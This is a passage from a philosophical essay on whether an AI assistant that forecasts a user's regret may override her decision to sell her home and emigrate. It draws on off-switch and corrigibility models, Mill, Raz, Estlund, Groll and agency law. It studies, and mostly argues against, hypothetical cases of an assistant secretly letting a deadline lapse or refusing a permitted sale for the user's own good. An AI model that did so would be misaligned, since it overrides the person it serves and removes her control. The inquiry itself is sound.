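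Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when further evidence isn't worth collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave an AI with values far from human ones. Even a perfect rule would produce an AI that people couldn't correct, though it would never need correcting. So the two disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no evidence would fix.

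Russell's 99.9% is a good answer if the losses are small and spread across many decisions. But an assistant might handle thousands of Ruth's errands almost perfectly and be wrong about one decision to emigrate, and she would not consider that a 0.1% loss. She would also find the mistake hard to correct. In a comment on the fragility paper, Gleave imagines an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you beg for chocolate, it may conclude that you are biased against admitting your plain tastes, because "it knows the real you".

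Hadfield-Menell accepts part of Yudkowsky's argument. He told AXRP that people would not need an off switch if designers had set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty had truly gone. He added that the uncertainty may never go entirely if people's preferences drift. Ruth, now forty-six, has changed since she wrote the first of those emails, so her assistant always has something new to learn from her. It therefore has a lasting reason to listen to her, but it has a reason to obey her only if her answer could still change its mind.

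### When each side knows something

Russell's group has since dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues gave each side private information. In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the AI knows which version its code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

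| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before it runs the code, she can't see which code it has, so her best policy is to refuse if her system is old and agree if it is new. This yields 1 on average. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So even a rational human can do worse by insisting that the AI always consult her. But if the AI could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2.

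Garber and colleagues proved that an AI never needs to defer to the human if it knows everything relevant that she knows, and that it can always defer if she knows everything it knows. The first result applies to Ruth's assistant only if it meets that condition, which is stricter than forecasting better than she does. The German algorithm that predicted re-employment was slightly more accurate than the job seekers, but the most accurate forecasts used both its predictions and theirs. If Ruth has reasons for going that she has never put in an email, her assistant doesn't meet the condition, however good its record.

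If one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. Ruth could tell the assistant everything and let it choose, or the assistant could tell Ruth everything and let her choose, and the two options would score equally in the model. But this assumes that Ruth is perfectly rational, and nobody can absorb ten years of data in an evening. Sharing only some of the information can also backfire, since in some versions of the game the AI defers less when the human is given more information.

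Asking also works only if the human understands why the machine is asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing. If the bracket gives way, the expected result is −840, and if the shelf is sound, it is +430. The human operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects the job to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. She would therefore approve it even if the robot asked. Asking costs 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls. (In this game the robot can't drop the plan itself. It can only proceed or ask.)

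If the operator knew that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would stop the job, and both would be better off. Likewise, an assistant's question helps Ruth only if she can recognise it as a warning. If it asks her to confirm every purchase, she will probably give the same absent-minded yes when it asks about the house.

### What the models count

In all these games, the designers have already decided what U stands for. A forecast of regret is direct evidence about U if U stands for how Ruth feels in a year, but much weaker evidence if it stands for what she would want with full information, because she might still choose to go. Milli and colleagues assume that the human knows what she values and errs only in choosing actions, so their model doesn't cover someone who is wrong or undecided about her values.

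The off-switch game also gives the plan the same value, U, whether the human approves it or the robot goes ahead without asking her. A good life that Ruth chose would get the same score as an equally good one that her assistant arranged. Deference therefore has value in the model only when it changes what happens, so its value shrinks as the robot gets better at predicting what the human wants.

It is easy to add the missing term v, the value to Ruth of making the decision herself. In the p and q example, deferring is then worth 10(p + q − 1) + v, and it beats acting alone when v > 10(q − p). With p at 0.8 and q at 0.99, v has to be more than 1.9. If the stakes are ten times higher, v has to be more than 19. On this approach, her right to decide has a finite value, which can be outweighed if the assistant is confident enough and the stakes are high enough.

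The 2025 paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids this by dividing an AI's objective into five parts, in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. So no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference, and the AI has the same reason to obey when it is certain as when it is in doubt. But the designers put deference first by choice, and their theorems show only that such a machine would obey. They don't explain why it should obey Ruth, who by assumption is the worse judge.

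## Does knowing better give the assistant the right to decide?

In the formal models, a machine obeys a person because her orders contain information, so Ruth's assistant has little reason to obey once it knows more than she does. John Stuart Mill also defended individual liberty partly on the ground of what the individual knows. He wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that each of us is the person most interested in our own well-being and has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else." Outsiders who interfere have to rely on "general presumptions," which may be false, or true of most people but not of the person in front of them.

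Ruth's assistant seems to remove this advantage. If people should run their own lives only because they know their own circumstances best, then Ruth's claim to decide weakens every time the assistant's forecasts improve, and a good enough assistant would have a better claim than hers.

Mill's argument is a little stronger than that, because it concerns motive as well as knowledge. Ruth will have to live through the year in Singapore, while the company that runs her assistant might earn a commission if she rents out the house instead of selling it. Mill's worry about general presumptions also applies to machines, since much of their accuracy comes from knowing what people in general are like. But regulators could ban the commission, and a presumption that is right nine times in ten is hard to dismiss, so anyone who thinks the decision is still Ruth's needs a further reason.

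### Choosing well and learning to choose

In *Liberal AI* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, considers what remains of the liberal case for free choice when machines know more than people do. He emphasises the "epistemic foundations" of that case in Mill and in the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among individuals. Sunstein proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that steer people towards what they would choose with adequate information and no behavioural biases, while leaving the other options open. These could reduce "internalities", the harms that people impose on their future selves, such as Ruth's regret. Sunstein had already discussed the same engines in *Brave New World?* (2025), under the heading of "paternalistic AI".

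He doesn't conclude that a machine may make the decision because it knows better. A Choice Engine might show Ruth the option of renting first, tell her how unlikely she is to get the house back, and then sell it if she still wanted to.

Brendan McCord argues in *Brave New Nudge*, his reply for the Cosmos Institute, that even this would threaten her freedom. Sunstein remarks that the words of *On Liberty* are epistemic but "the music is romantic", and McCord thinks he should have heeded the romantic side. Mill also wrote that people exercise perception, judgment and moral preference only in making choices, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. On this reading, choosing matters because it develops the chooser's powers, whether or not she chooses well.

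McCord imagines a woman who accepts an engine's recommendation for a car. Doing this once hardly matters. If she does it for every significant choice over a decade, she can still opt out at any time, but she has little judgment left for choosing on her own. The more the engine outperforms her, the more sensible it is to defer to it, and deferring gives her less practice, which widens the gap. On McCord's reading of Hayek, much of the knowledge Hayek cared about comes into existence only as people act and live with the consequences, so nobody can collect it beforehand. Some of what the assistant would need to know about Ruth's life in Singapore will therefore exist only if she goes.

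McCord also objects to the phrase "free from behavioral biases". Somebody has to decide what counts as a bias, and in practice the engine does. Ruth's assistant could classify her wish to live abroad as over-optimism, in which case the idealised Ruth, with that bias removed, stays at home, or as a lifelong value, in which case she goes. Ten years of emails might support either reading. Ruth would see only the recommendation, and might mistake it for a discovery about herself.

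Sunstein's best answer is that people care about different things, which is a reason to personalise the engines and to insist on a high degree of free choice. He also wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation. Ruth could tell her assistant that she would rather have lived abroad than be comfortable, and a personalised engine would then stop correcting her choices towards comfort. This answers much of the complaint about bias, although the assistant still has to decide whether to believe her.

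People who choose freely with good advice can also learn to choose. If Ruth lets a machine pick her car insurance, she has more time to think about moving to Singapore, and a machine that describes an ordinary working week there may improve her judgment. McCord's worry applies mainly to choices that people make often. Ruth will probably emigrate only once, so overriding her would deprive her of little practice. And if choosing is valuable because it exercises her judgment, a bad enough result could outweigh that value.

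So neither of them fully explains why Ruth's assistant shouldn't stop her, though neither would want it to. In the interview *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Sunstein contrasted Mill's liberalism with a Kantian kind that treats human dignity as "bedrock". On a Kantian view, Ruth's right to decide doesn't depend on her knowing best, so she keeps it even if the assistant forecasts better than she does. But calling dignity bedrock leaves it unexplained, and several philosophers have tried to say more about how knowledge and authority are related.

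### Authority as a service

The theory kindest to the assistant comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. This requires two things:

1. The person would act better on the reasons that apply to her by following the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons herself.
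2. On the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for herself.

When both conditions hold, the directive replaces her own judgment rather than becoming another consideration for her to weigh. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum, 2024) retells Raz's example of Ann, a banker who has to decide on an investment after an exhausting day. Her exhaustion has no bearing on whether the investment is good, but it gives her a reason not to act on her own assessment. Raz calls this an exclusionary reason. Ruth may have one too if she is deciding to emigrate at the end of a terrible week.

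The off-switch figures show why the directive has to replace Ruth's judgment. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and Ruth 80%, the assistant is more likely than not to be right when they disagree. Ruth therefore gains from its advice only if she follows it when she thinks it is wrong.

A superhuman assistant would easily meet Raz's first condition on most subjects. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers whether a superintelligent AI could legitimately govern people, and points out that Raz requires them only to assess an authority's track record, not to understand its reasoning. The assistant therefore wouldn't have to explain itself, but Ruth would have to be able to assess its record. She can check how well it has predicted her reactions to hotels and dinner guests, but not to emigrating, which she has never done.

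How much the second condition protects her depends on why deciding for herself matters. If it is one good thing among others, like the term v in the off-switch calculation, then the benefit of a good enough forecast can outweigh it.

For some choices, however, part of what makes the result good is that the person chose it. If a matchmaker could pick Ruth a perfect husband, she would still have reason to want a marriage she had chosen, and a more accurate matchmaker could not give her that. Her plan to live abroad once in her life is probably like this, but the choice between putting the house on the market in March or May is not. Under Raz's theory, she may therefore have good reason to follow the assistant on the parts of her instruction that concern the date and the asking price, but not on whether to go. The sale itself is harder to classify because it is both a financial transaction and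 her decision to give up her parents' home.

Another objection is that Raz's test counts some people as authorities who aren't. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, attributes this criticism to the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If Ruth's neighbour is a brilliant investor, Ruth might do better by following the neighbour's orders about shares. But the neighbour has no right to order Ruth to sell any, and Ruth wouldn't wrong her by ignoring the order. Raz has said that meeting the first condition isn't enough. If so, something other than superior knowledge has to explain who may give orders to whom.

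Even a generous reading of Raz wouldn't justify overriding someone secretly. On his account, authorities work by issuing directives that people follow. An assistant that tells Ruth "Don't sell" is at least trying to guide her. An assistant that secretly lets the deadline pass gives her no directive, so she can't act better on her own reasons by following it.

### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) denies that knowledge brings authority. He calls inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy", and answers the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" It makes sense to defer to a good doctor, but Estlund says the doctor's right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent.

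Estlund had tried out the argument in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. There he looks for a premise that would connect expertise to authority. The obvious candidate is that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. To find out whether Catholics may rule, we would then only have to decide whether Catholicism is true, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide it. Similarly, if Ruth's assistant were allowed to override her whenever it knew better, it would also judge whether it knew better.

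Estlund argues that expertise can justify political authority if the claim to expertise is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a more satisfying answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's requirement came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

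Estlund's requirement raises a different difficulty in Ruth's case. It protects people who reasonably doubt that the experts are experts, but Ruth may agree that her assistant is usually right about her and tell it to sell the house anyway. The claim to expertise is then acceptable to Ruth, the only person it concerns, so the requirement doesn't protect her decision.

Estlund's point about consent still protects Ruth. A patient can believe that her surgeon never makes mistakes and still refuse the operation. Similarly, Ruth engaged the assistant to act for her but hasn't agreed to let it overrule her. Estlund also asks whether a refusal of consent could ever be void, as an agreement made under threat is. If so, some people could come under an authority they had refused. But a refusal seems unlikely to be void when it puts only Ruth's own happiness at risk.

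Giving the decision to the better judge also has a practical problem. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of Estlund's treatment of rule by the knowledgeable, observes that the available options may depend on who is deciding. A worse judge with better options can therefore end up with a better outcome. Ruth could ring the company and ask to work from home for the first six months. If the assistant compared only going and staying and decided for her, it might never find out that the company would have agreed.

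*Automatic Authorities* (2024) describes three standards for justifying power. The "what" standard covers the ends that power serves, the "how" standard covers the procedures for using it, and the "who" standard covers whether the right party holds it. Better forecasts help an assistant meet the "what" standard, but they do nothing to show that the assistant is the right party to decide where Ruth lives.

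### Weighing a wish and obeying it

Daniel Groll's account explains what Ruth has that the assistant lacks. He describes two patients who need feeding tubes but refuse the surgery. Bob understands the risks and benefits and doesn't think the operation is worth it. Carl is confused, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, and has never been competent to decide. If neither gets the tube, the person in charge of each case could give the same explanation: "He doesn't want it."

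Those words mean different things in the two cases. Carl's surrogate asks what would be best for Carl. Forcing surgery on him would be traumatic, and getting his own way may be good for him in itself, so his wish outweighs everything else. Groll calls a will like this "substantially decisive". Bob's will is "structurally decisive". His refusal is an order that only he is entitled to give, and it means the doctor should not weigh what would be good for him.

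To show that the difference matters, Groll imagines a doctor who treats Bob as if he were Carl. She considers Bob's good, gives great weight to his wishes, and says she has decided he shouldn't have the operation because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he asked for, but he could fairly object that it wasn't her decision.

The robot in the off-switch game is in the same position as this doctor. It lets the human decide because it calculates that this will produce the best result for her. If Ruth's assistant worked that way, it might sell the house tonight as she asked and still fail to respect her will, because a slightly more confident forecast would have led it to refuse. Adding a value for her autonomy to the calculation wouldn't solve this, since her wish would still be one of the things the assistant weighs.

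Groll also explains why Ruth's instruction can matter even if it contains no new information. On Groll's account, she is giving an order, and you can have a reason to carry out an order even if you know it will do no good. By contrast, if you know that a claim is false, someone's assurance that it is true gives you no reason to believe it.

Groll admits the weak point here. He considers several explanations of when it is wrong to act for someone's good without treating their will as settling the matter. He prefers the one that applies when the person can judge soundly and the other party steps in partly because it expects them not to. An assistant that overrode Ruth because it thought she was judging badly would be doing this. But sometimes the expectation is correct, and Groll calls it a "hard question" why stepping in should be wrong then. He says he would need an account of what makes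 autonomy valuable to answer it, and he postpones giving one. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul, 2022) reports that his later work treats the wrong as a violation of rights. That describes the wrong more precisely but doesn't explain why someone should keep the right when we know she is mistaken.

Van Oosterum thinks that views like Groll's protect competent people's choices too strongly. He adapts a case about a young man, Tom, who wants to kill himself over a disappointment such as not getting a job. Tom is competent, knows he will probably change his mind, and has refused his friends' appeals. It seems right to stop him. But if his will excluded his own good from consideration, his friends could not act on the fact that he was about to lose everything. Van Oosterum would instead treat autonomy and well-being as ordinary reasons and weigh them against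 each other.

Tom's case is a good reason to doubt that a competent refusal rules out every consideration of a person's good, however much is at stake. But it does little to justify Ruth's assistant in stopping her, because she risks a bad year and the loss of a house, which is roughly what people risk when they marry or start a restaurant. If van Oosterum is right, though, her protection from interference depends on how much is at stake and how much weight her autonomy carries, so an assistant that foresaw something much worse than regret might be justified in stopping her.

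### Doing someone else's choosing

An assistant could try to avoid these objections by setting Ruth's welfare aside and acting only on what she would want if she were fully informed. That sounds less paternalistic, because the standard is her own.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whom Groll quotes, defines paternalism in a way that covers this case too. On her definition, someone acts paternalistically if they take over a matter that is properly another person's to handle because they think they know better or could carry it out better. They need not be acting for the other person's good, as the usual view requires. An assistant that kept the house because the "real" Ruth would want to keep it would be substituting its judgment for hers on a question that is hers to answer, whether it was pursuing her interest or her informed preference.

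LSE's *Identity Threat* applies Shiffrin's idea to a choice much like Ruth's. Tina is a better judge than Ursula of where Ursula should study, and steers the decision toward the place she thinks best. Ursula may well concede that Tina is better at choosing courses, but is unlikely to agree that this entitles Tina to guide her life. She can resent the interference even if Tina meant it kindly.

Shiffrin's account depends on knowing which matters belong to whom. Ruth's job and house are clearly hers to decide about, but it is less clear who should decide about the many things she has handed over to the assistant. If she asks for the 9 a.m. flight and the assistant books the 10 a.m. one because it knows she hates early starts, it has substituted its judgment for hers, unless she had delegated the choice of flights. The account also assumes that Ruth has authority over her own affairs, so it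 can't persuade someone who thinks she loses that authority by being the worse judge.

### What the law asks of an agent

Lawyers have long dealt with agents who sometimes know better than the people they act for. American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law on the subject, parts of which appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Its rules apply to persons, so they don't directly govern software, but they show how the law has handled the same conflict.

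An agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". The agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and must also comply with "all lawful instructions" about the work. These duties conflict when an instruction seems likely to harm the principal, and the rules contain no exception for that case. An agent who can't accept the instruction may resign by telling the principal. A trustee, by contrast, manages property for someone else's benefit and can often act against that person's wishes.

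These rules do allow for some prediction. An agent has authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated. That authority ends if circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to accept the job and then boards a long flight, and an hour later the police arrest the company's directors for fraud. A human agent in that position should not send the acceptance. The agent would be predicting what Ruth would say now if someone could ask her. Predicting her regret next year is different, because in the original case she is available tonight and has just confirmed the instruction.

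The rules also address the worry about the assistant's motives. An agent who would earn a commission if Ruth rented out the house must get her consent to take the commission. Her consent is valid only if the agent first discloses the facts that might affect her judgment.

Some laws give agents more freedom. A Guam statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Agent Disobeying Instructions*, lets an agent disobey when doing so is clearly in the principal's interest and "there is not time to communicate" with them. Even this rule wouldn't help Ruth's assistant, because it lets an agent act on a prediction when there is no time to ask, and the assistant has already asked and received an answer.

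### Where the accounts disagree about Ruth

None of these accounts supports an assistant that secretly lets the offer lapse. They differ more on the two variations in the table: an assistant that is almost never wrong, and one that openly declines to sell the house but leaves Ruth free to sell it another way.

| Account | The assistant's forecasts are right 99.9% of the time | The assistant openly declines to handle the sale |
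|---|---|---|
| Sunstein | It can give better advice, but the choice stays open | Acceptable if selling another way is easy |
| McCord | She has more reason to defer, so her judgment is at greater risk | She still has to weigh the choice herself |
| Raz | It may gain authority, except where choosing for herself matters more | His test doesn't apply, since she has no directive to follow |
| Estlund | It still needs her consent | It isn't ruling her, so it needs no authority |
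| Groll | Her will still settles the matter | Wrong if its only reason is her own good |
| Shiffrin | The decision is still hers | Paternalistic if it declines because it knows better |
| American Law Institute | It must still follow lawful instructions | An agent may give up the role |

Open refusal is the harder case, and the comparison with medicine left it unresolved. Groll accepts that a doctor may decline to operate for reasons that have nothing to do with Bob. On one view he considers, Bob can demand that the doctor not refuse purely for Bob's own good. Shiffrin similarly distinguishes paternalism from conscientious objection. A human agent usually has such reasons. An estate agent who thinks Ruth is making a mistake can turn down the sale because the agent doesn't want an unhappy client or would feel guilty.

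Ruth's assistant has few such reasons. It has no free time to protect, and it is doubtful that it has a conscience the sale could trouble. Its provider might bar it from handling any property sales for fear of being sued, which would not insult Ruth. But if it sells houses for other customers and refuses to sell hers only because it expects her to regret it, it is refusing entirely for her own good. This is much less harmful than a secret override, because she can ring an estate agent in the morning. On the views of Groll and Shiffrin, though, the assistant would still be treating her decision as one that needs its approval.

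## When does better detection of poor choices become paternalism?

The designers of an assistant that refuses to sell Ruth's house might reply that it respects her decisions and steps in only when her decision-making has gone wrong, for example because she misread a contract or was too upset to think. Most opponents of paternalism accept this kind of interference, which philosophers call soft paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes with a choice for the chooser's own good only when the choice is uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism interferes even with informed, voluntary choices.

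Soft paternalism seems to permit little interference because people notice only each other's more obvious mistakes. An assistant that noticed nearly all of a person's mistakes could interfere with most of what that person does on the same grounds.

### The unsafe bridge

The classic example comes from Mill's *On Liberty*. A man is about to cross a bridge that is certain to give way, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

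Mill kept this permission narrow. If the bridge is merely dangerous, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not stop him. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

Ruth's assistant has all evening to warn her, and a 90% chance of regret is a danger rather than a certainty. Once she has heard the forecast, even one of 99.9% wouldn't make her like the man in Mill's example, because the bystander's excuse for stopping him also depends on his ignorance. If someone had told the man that the bridge would collapse and he stepped onto it anyway, it would be much less clear that the bystander was saving him from something he didn't choose.

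### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into a detailed theory. He was writing about what a state may criminalize, but his account of voluntary choice is useful well beyond criminal law.

Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A perfectly voluntary choice is one that a competent adult makes calmly and deliberately, knowing all the relevant facts and under no coercive pressure. Misinformation, alcohol, neurotic compulsion, unsettling emotions and poor reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. Someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, thinking it is salt, is at the other extreme. Most choices fall in between, and Feinberg grants that perhaps none are perfectly voluntary.

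Joel Feinberg asks whether a choice is "voluntary enough". The philosopher Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that this standard rises with the size and irreversibility of the harm a person risks. A drunk man's order for a ham sandwich is voluntary enough because the sandwich won't hurt him, but if he decides, equally drunk, to race his car along an empty private road, that choice may not be.

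A choice can be voluntary and still be foolish. Feinberg lists five things that determine whether a risk is reasonable: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to achieve their goal, how much that goal matters to them, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. Outsiders can often judge the probabilities better than the person can, but Feinberg calls the importance of the goal "intimately personal", and outsiders find it very hard to judge.

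Ruth's assistant has good evidence that she will regret going, and it can point out that renting out the house would be safer than selling it. But it doesn't know how much having lived abroad once would be worth to her, and that is her judgment to make. Feinberg defends people who would rather have an exciting life now and let their future selves bear the consequences. Preferences can be a person's own even if others find them unreasonable.

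Arneson applies this to regret. Suppose some young people take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to wish they had never started. On Feinberg's view, their later regret provides no soft-paternalist reason to stop them, because voluntariness concerns the quality of the choice when they make it. So Ruth's future regret is not in itself a defect in her choice, though her ignorance of it might be. The assistant can remedy that ignorance by telling her.

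### How a rare exception comes to cover most of life

Hard and soft paternalists disagree only about risks that are both unreasonable and voluntary. Feinberg suggests cigarette smoking as a possible example, but asks whether any such choices exist. If a detector could find a missed fact, a bad mood or a slip in reasoning behind almost every foolish decision, hardly any of those decisions would count as fully voluntary. A soft paternalist could then end up stopping nearly everything a hard paternalist would, without having changed their principles.

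Some invented figures show how quickly this could happen. Suppose that of 1,000 choices a person makes, 50 are seriously uninformed and another 700 have some smaller defect, perhaps because she was tired or skipped the small print. A watchful friend might notice 30 of the serious defects and 14 of the smaller ones. An assistant might notice 99.9% of both. If anyone who notices a defect may interfere, the friend may interfere with 44 of her choices and the assistant with about 749, or three quarters of them.

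Feinberg's sliding standard prevents some of this, because it is lenient about minor choices and most of the 700 would be about things like sandwiches. But it is strictest for decisions that are risky and hard to undo, such as marrying, emigrating or selling a family home. People often make these decisions when they are highly emotional, and nobody can know all the relevant facts about a marriage beforehand. The assistant would therefore leave Ruth's minor choices alone and find grounds to interfere with the decisions that matter most to her. Arneson points out that a soft paternalist can't raise the standard of voluntariness too far without trivialising the view as an account of self-determination.

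Disagreeing with the assistant can also start to count as a defect in a person's choice. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that she is 90% likely to regret going, and she answers that it has misjudged her. If its forecast is sound, she has a false belief that matters to her decision, and that makes her choice less voluntary. On that reasoning, a warning would leave her free to decide only if she believed it. A soft paternalist can avoid this result only by saying that a competent person who has heard and understood the evidence is informed, even if she draws the wrong conclusion from it.

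### Correct flags and wrong ones

A machine allowed to act on such defects may often detect them where there are none. This is a serious problem for ordinary detectors but much less so for very good ones. Suppose that, out of 1,000 choices, the assistant looks only for the 50 that are seriously uninformed and is equally accurate about those and the other 950.

| Accuracy | Uninformed choices flagged, out of 50 | Other choices flagged, out of 950 | Share of flags that are wrong |
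|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 0.95 | 2% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 choices are seriously uninformed, and an assistant correctly classifies 95% of both the informed and the uninformed ones. It would flag about 95 choices and be wrong about half of them, because 5% of the 950 adequately informed choices is as many as 95% of the 50 uninformed ones. Blocking every flagged choice would then stop one adequately informed decision for each uninformed one. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one flag in 50 would be wrong. The assistant has to be more accurate when uninformed choices are rarer. If only five choices in 1,000 were seriously uninformed, about one flag in six would be wrong even at 99.9% accuracy.

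Better accuracy can therefore answer the objection that the assistant will make mistakes, but not Estlund's objection that knowing better doesn't give anyone authority over others.

Feinberg argues that a choice that is not voluntary isn't really the person's own, so stopping it takes nothing from them. That seems right about the arsenic, since nobody chose to eat it, but the argument becomes less convincing as the defects get smaller. Arneson describes a man who impulsively decides to race his car on a foggy road. The decision may be entirely in character, and he might be indignant if anyone told him it wasn't his. Similarly, a bad week at work may have influenced Ruth's decision to emigrate, but the decision could still be her own. The more defects an assistant can detect, the more of its interventions will concern imperfect choices that are clearly the person's own.

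### Conly and Waldron

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks it shouldn't matter so much whose choice it is. In *Against Autonomy*, which Sunstein reviewed in The New York Review of Books in 2013, she argues that people predictably make bad choices about things such as health, debt and saving, and that governments should sometimes stop them because autonomy is "not valuable enough to offset what we lose". She would ban cigarettes even for smokers who understand the risks, which makes her position a form of hard paternalism.

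Conly sets four conditions for a paternalistic measure. The activity it targets must conflict with people's long-term ends, as they judge them. The measure must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks (including the frustration it causes), and it must do better than the reasonable alternatives. She wants to correct how people pursue their goals and leave the choice of goals to them.

These conditions don't clearly justify overriding Ruth, because living abroad is one of her long-term ends and telling her the forecast is a reasonable alternative. But Conly's argument would be stronger in other cases if machines could identify the people whose choices defeat their own aims. Sunstein objects that coercion is blunt. Someone who keeps putting off a diet may have weak willpower or may care more about good meals than about losing weight, and a general rule treats both alike. A personal assistant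 might restrict only the person whose eating defeats her own aims, which would avoid much of the harm that blunt rules do to people who know what they want.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objects even to much gentler interference. In a 2014 essay, also in The New York Review of Books, he discusses nudges, which steer people by rearranging their options without removing any. For example, an employer might enrol everyone in a pension plan unless they opt out. This exploits workers' inertia to increase their savings but leaves them as passive as before. Waldron thinks nudging may offend against dignity, by which he means a person's sense of her own worth as a chooser. He accepts that the people doing the nudging may be right about what is good for her, so greater accuracy wouldn't remove his objection.

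Waldron accepts that such measures seem sensible one at a time, but he worries about a "nudge-world" in which somebody has arranged almost every choice. An assistant that acted on 749 defects in every 1,000 choices would create something close to that. Waldron doesn't say how much steering is too much, and he admits to being a poor chooser who appreciates some help. His argument therefore supports limiting the total amount of interference more than it supports forbidding any particular instance. It also applies less to an assistant that explains what it is doing, since he grants that openness might reduce the affront.

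The philosopher Joseph Heath replied in *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, a post on his blog In Due Course, that people need to get away from this way of thinking, which he calls "Enlightenment 1.0". In his book *Enlightenment 2.0*, he emphasises how much people depend on their surroundings to reason well. If he is right, arranging those surroundings well needn't insult anyone. But even if everyone needs such support, we still have to decide who should design Ruth's.

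### Choice engines and the opt-out

Sunstein's choice engines are meant to give people the benefits of detection without taking away the choice. His examples in *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities* (2024) include choosing a car or a household appliance. Suppose one car costs $2,000 less than another but uses $500 more fuel a year, and the buyer will keep whichever she chooses for eight years. The car with the lower price will cost her $2,000 more overall. She might overlook this because she doesn't know the fuel costs, or because she gives too little weight to later expenses.

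A choice engine could detect either problem. It could then show her the total cost, put the other car at the top of the list, or select that car by default. Each of these changes what she sees or what happens if she does nothing, but she could still buy the first car if she liked it better.

Sunstein keeps the opt-out partly because tastes differ and partly because choice engines can go wrong. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he warns that companies might use the engines to exploit people's biases, and that the engines might themselves be biased, including in ways that no human is and nobody can anticipate. In his review of Conly, he called freedom of choice a safety valve against official error, and an opt-out similarly protects a buyer whose engine has misjudged her.

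Differing tastes and honest errors become weaker reasons for an opt-out as the engines improve. A highly personalised engine would account for a buyer's unusual tastes, and a highly accurate one would rarely make a mistake. If those were the only reasons for the opt-out, designers could eventually remove it. Sunstein also wants the engines to preserve autonomy, which is a reason to keep the opt-out even if an engine never made a mistake.

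An opt-out also has to be usable. Mill made a similar point about taxes on alcohol, which he said amount to a prohibition for anyone who can't afford the higher price. If Ruth could sell the house only by completing forms every evening for a week, the assistant would formally leave the decision to her but make it very hard to carry out. People may stop using even an easy opt-out because, as McCord wrote for the Cosmos Institute, overriding a system that is usually right can start to feel like pride.

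### Is there an error-free Ruth to find?

A car's fuel bill is a fact, so an engine can be right or wrong about it. Correcting a bias is more complicated because somebody has to work out what the person would have preferred without it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who try to do this. These economists treat inconsistencies in people's choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification" and argue that it implicitly pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose true preferences would emerge if someone removed the shell.

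A choice of dessert shows why they doubt this picture. Suppose Ruth takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front and fruit when it puts fruit there. She finds whichever is in front more tempting, though she hasn't misunderstood what either dessert contains or made a mistake in logic. If someone corrected all her errors of reasoning, she might still be tempted this way, so there may be no further fact about which dessert she really prefers. The same could be true of her choice between home and Singapore. She may want to go when she talks to an old friend who lives abroad and want to stay when she is in her garden, without either mood being distorted.

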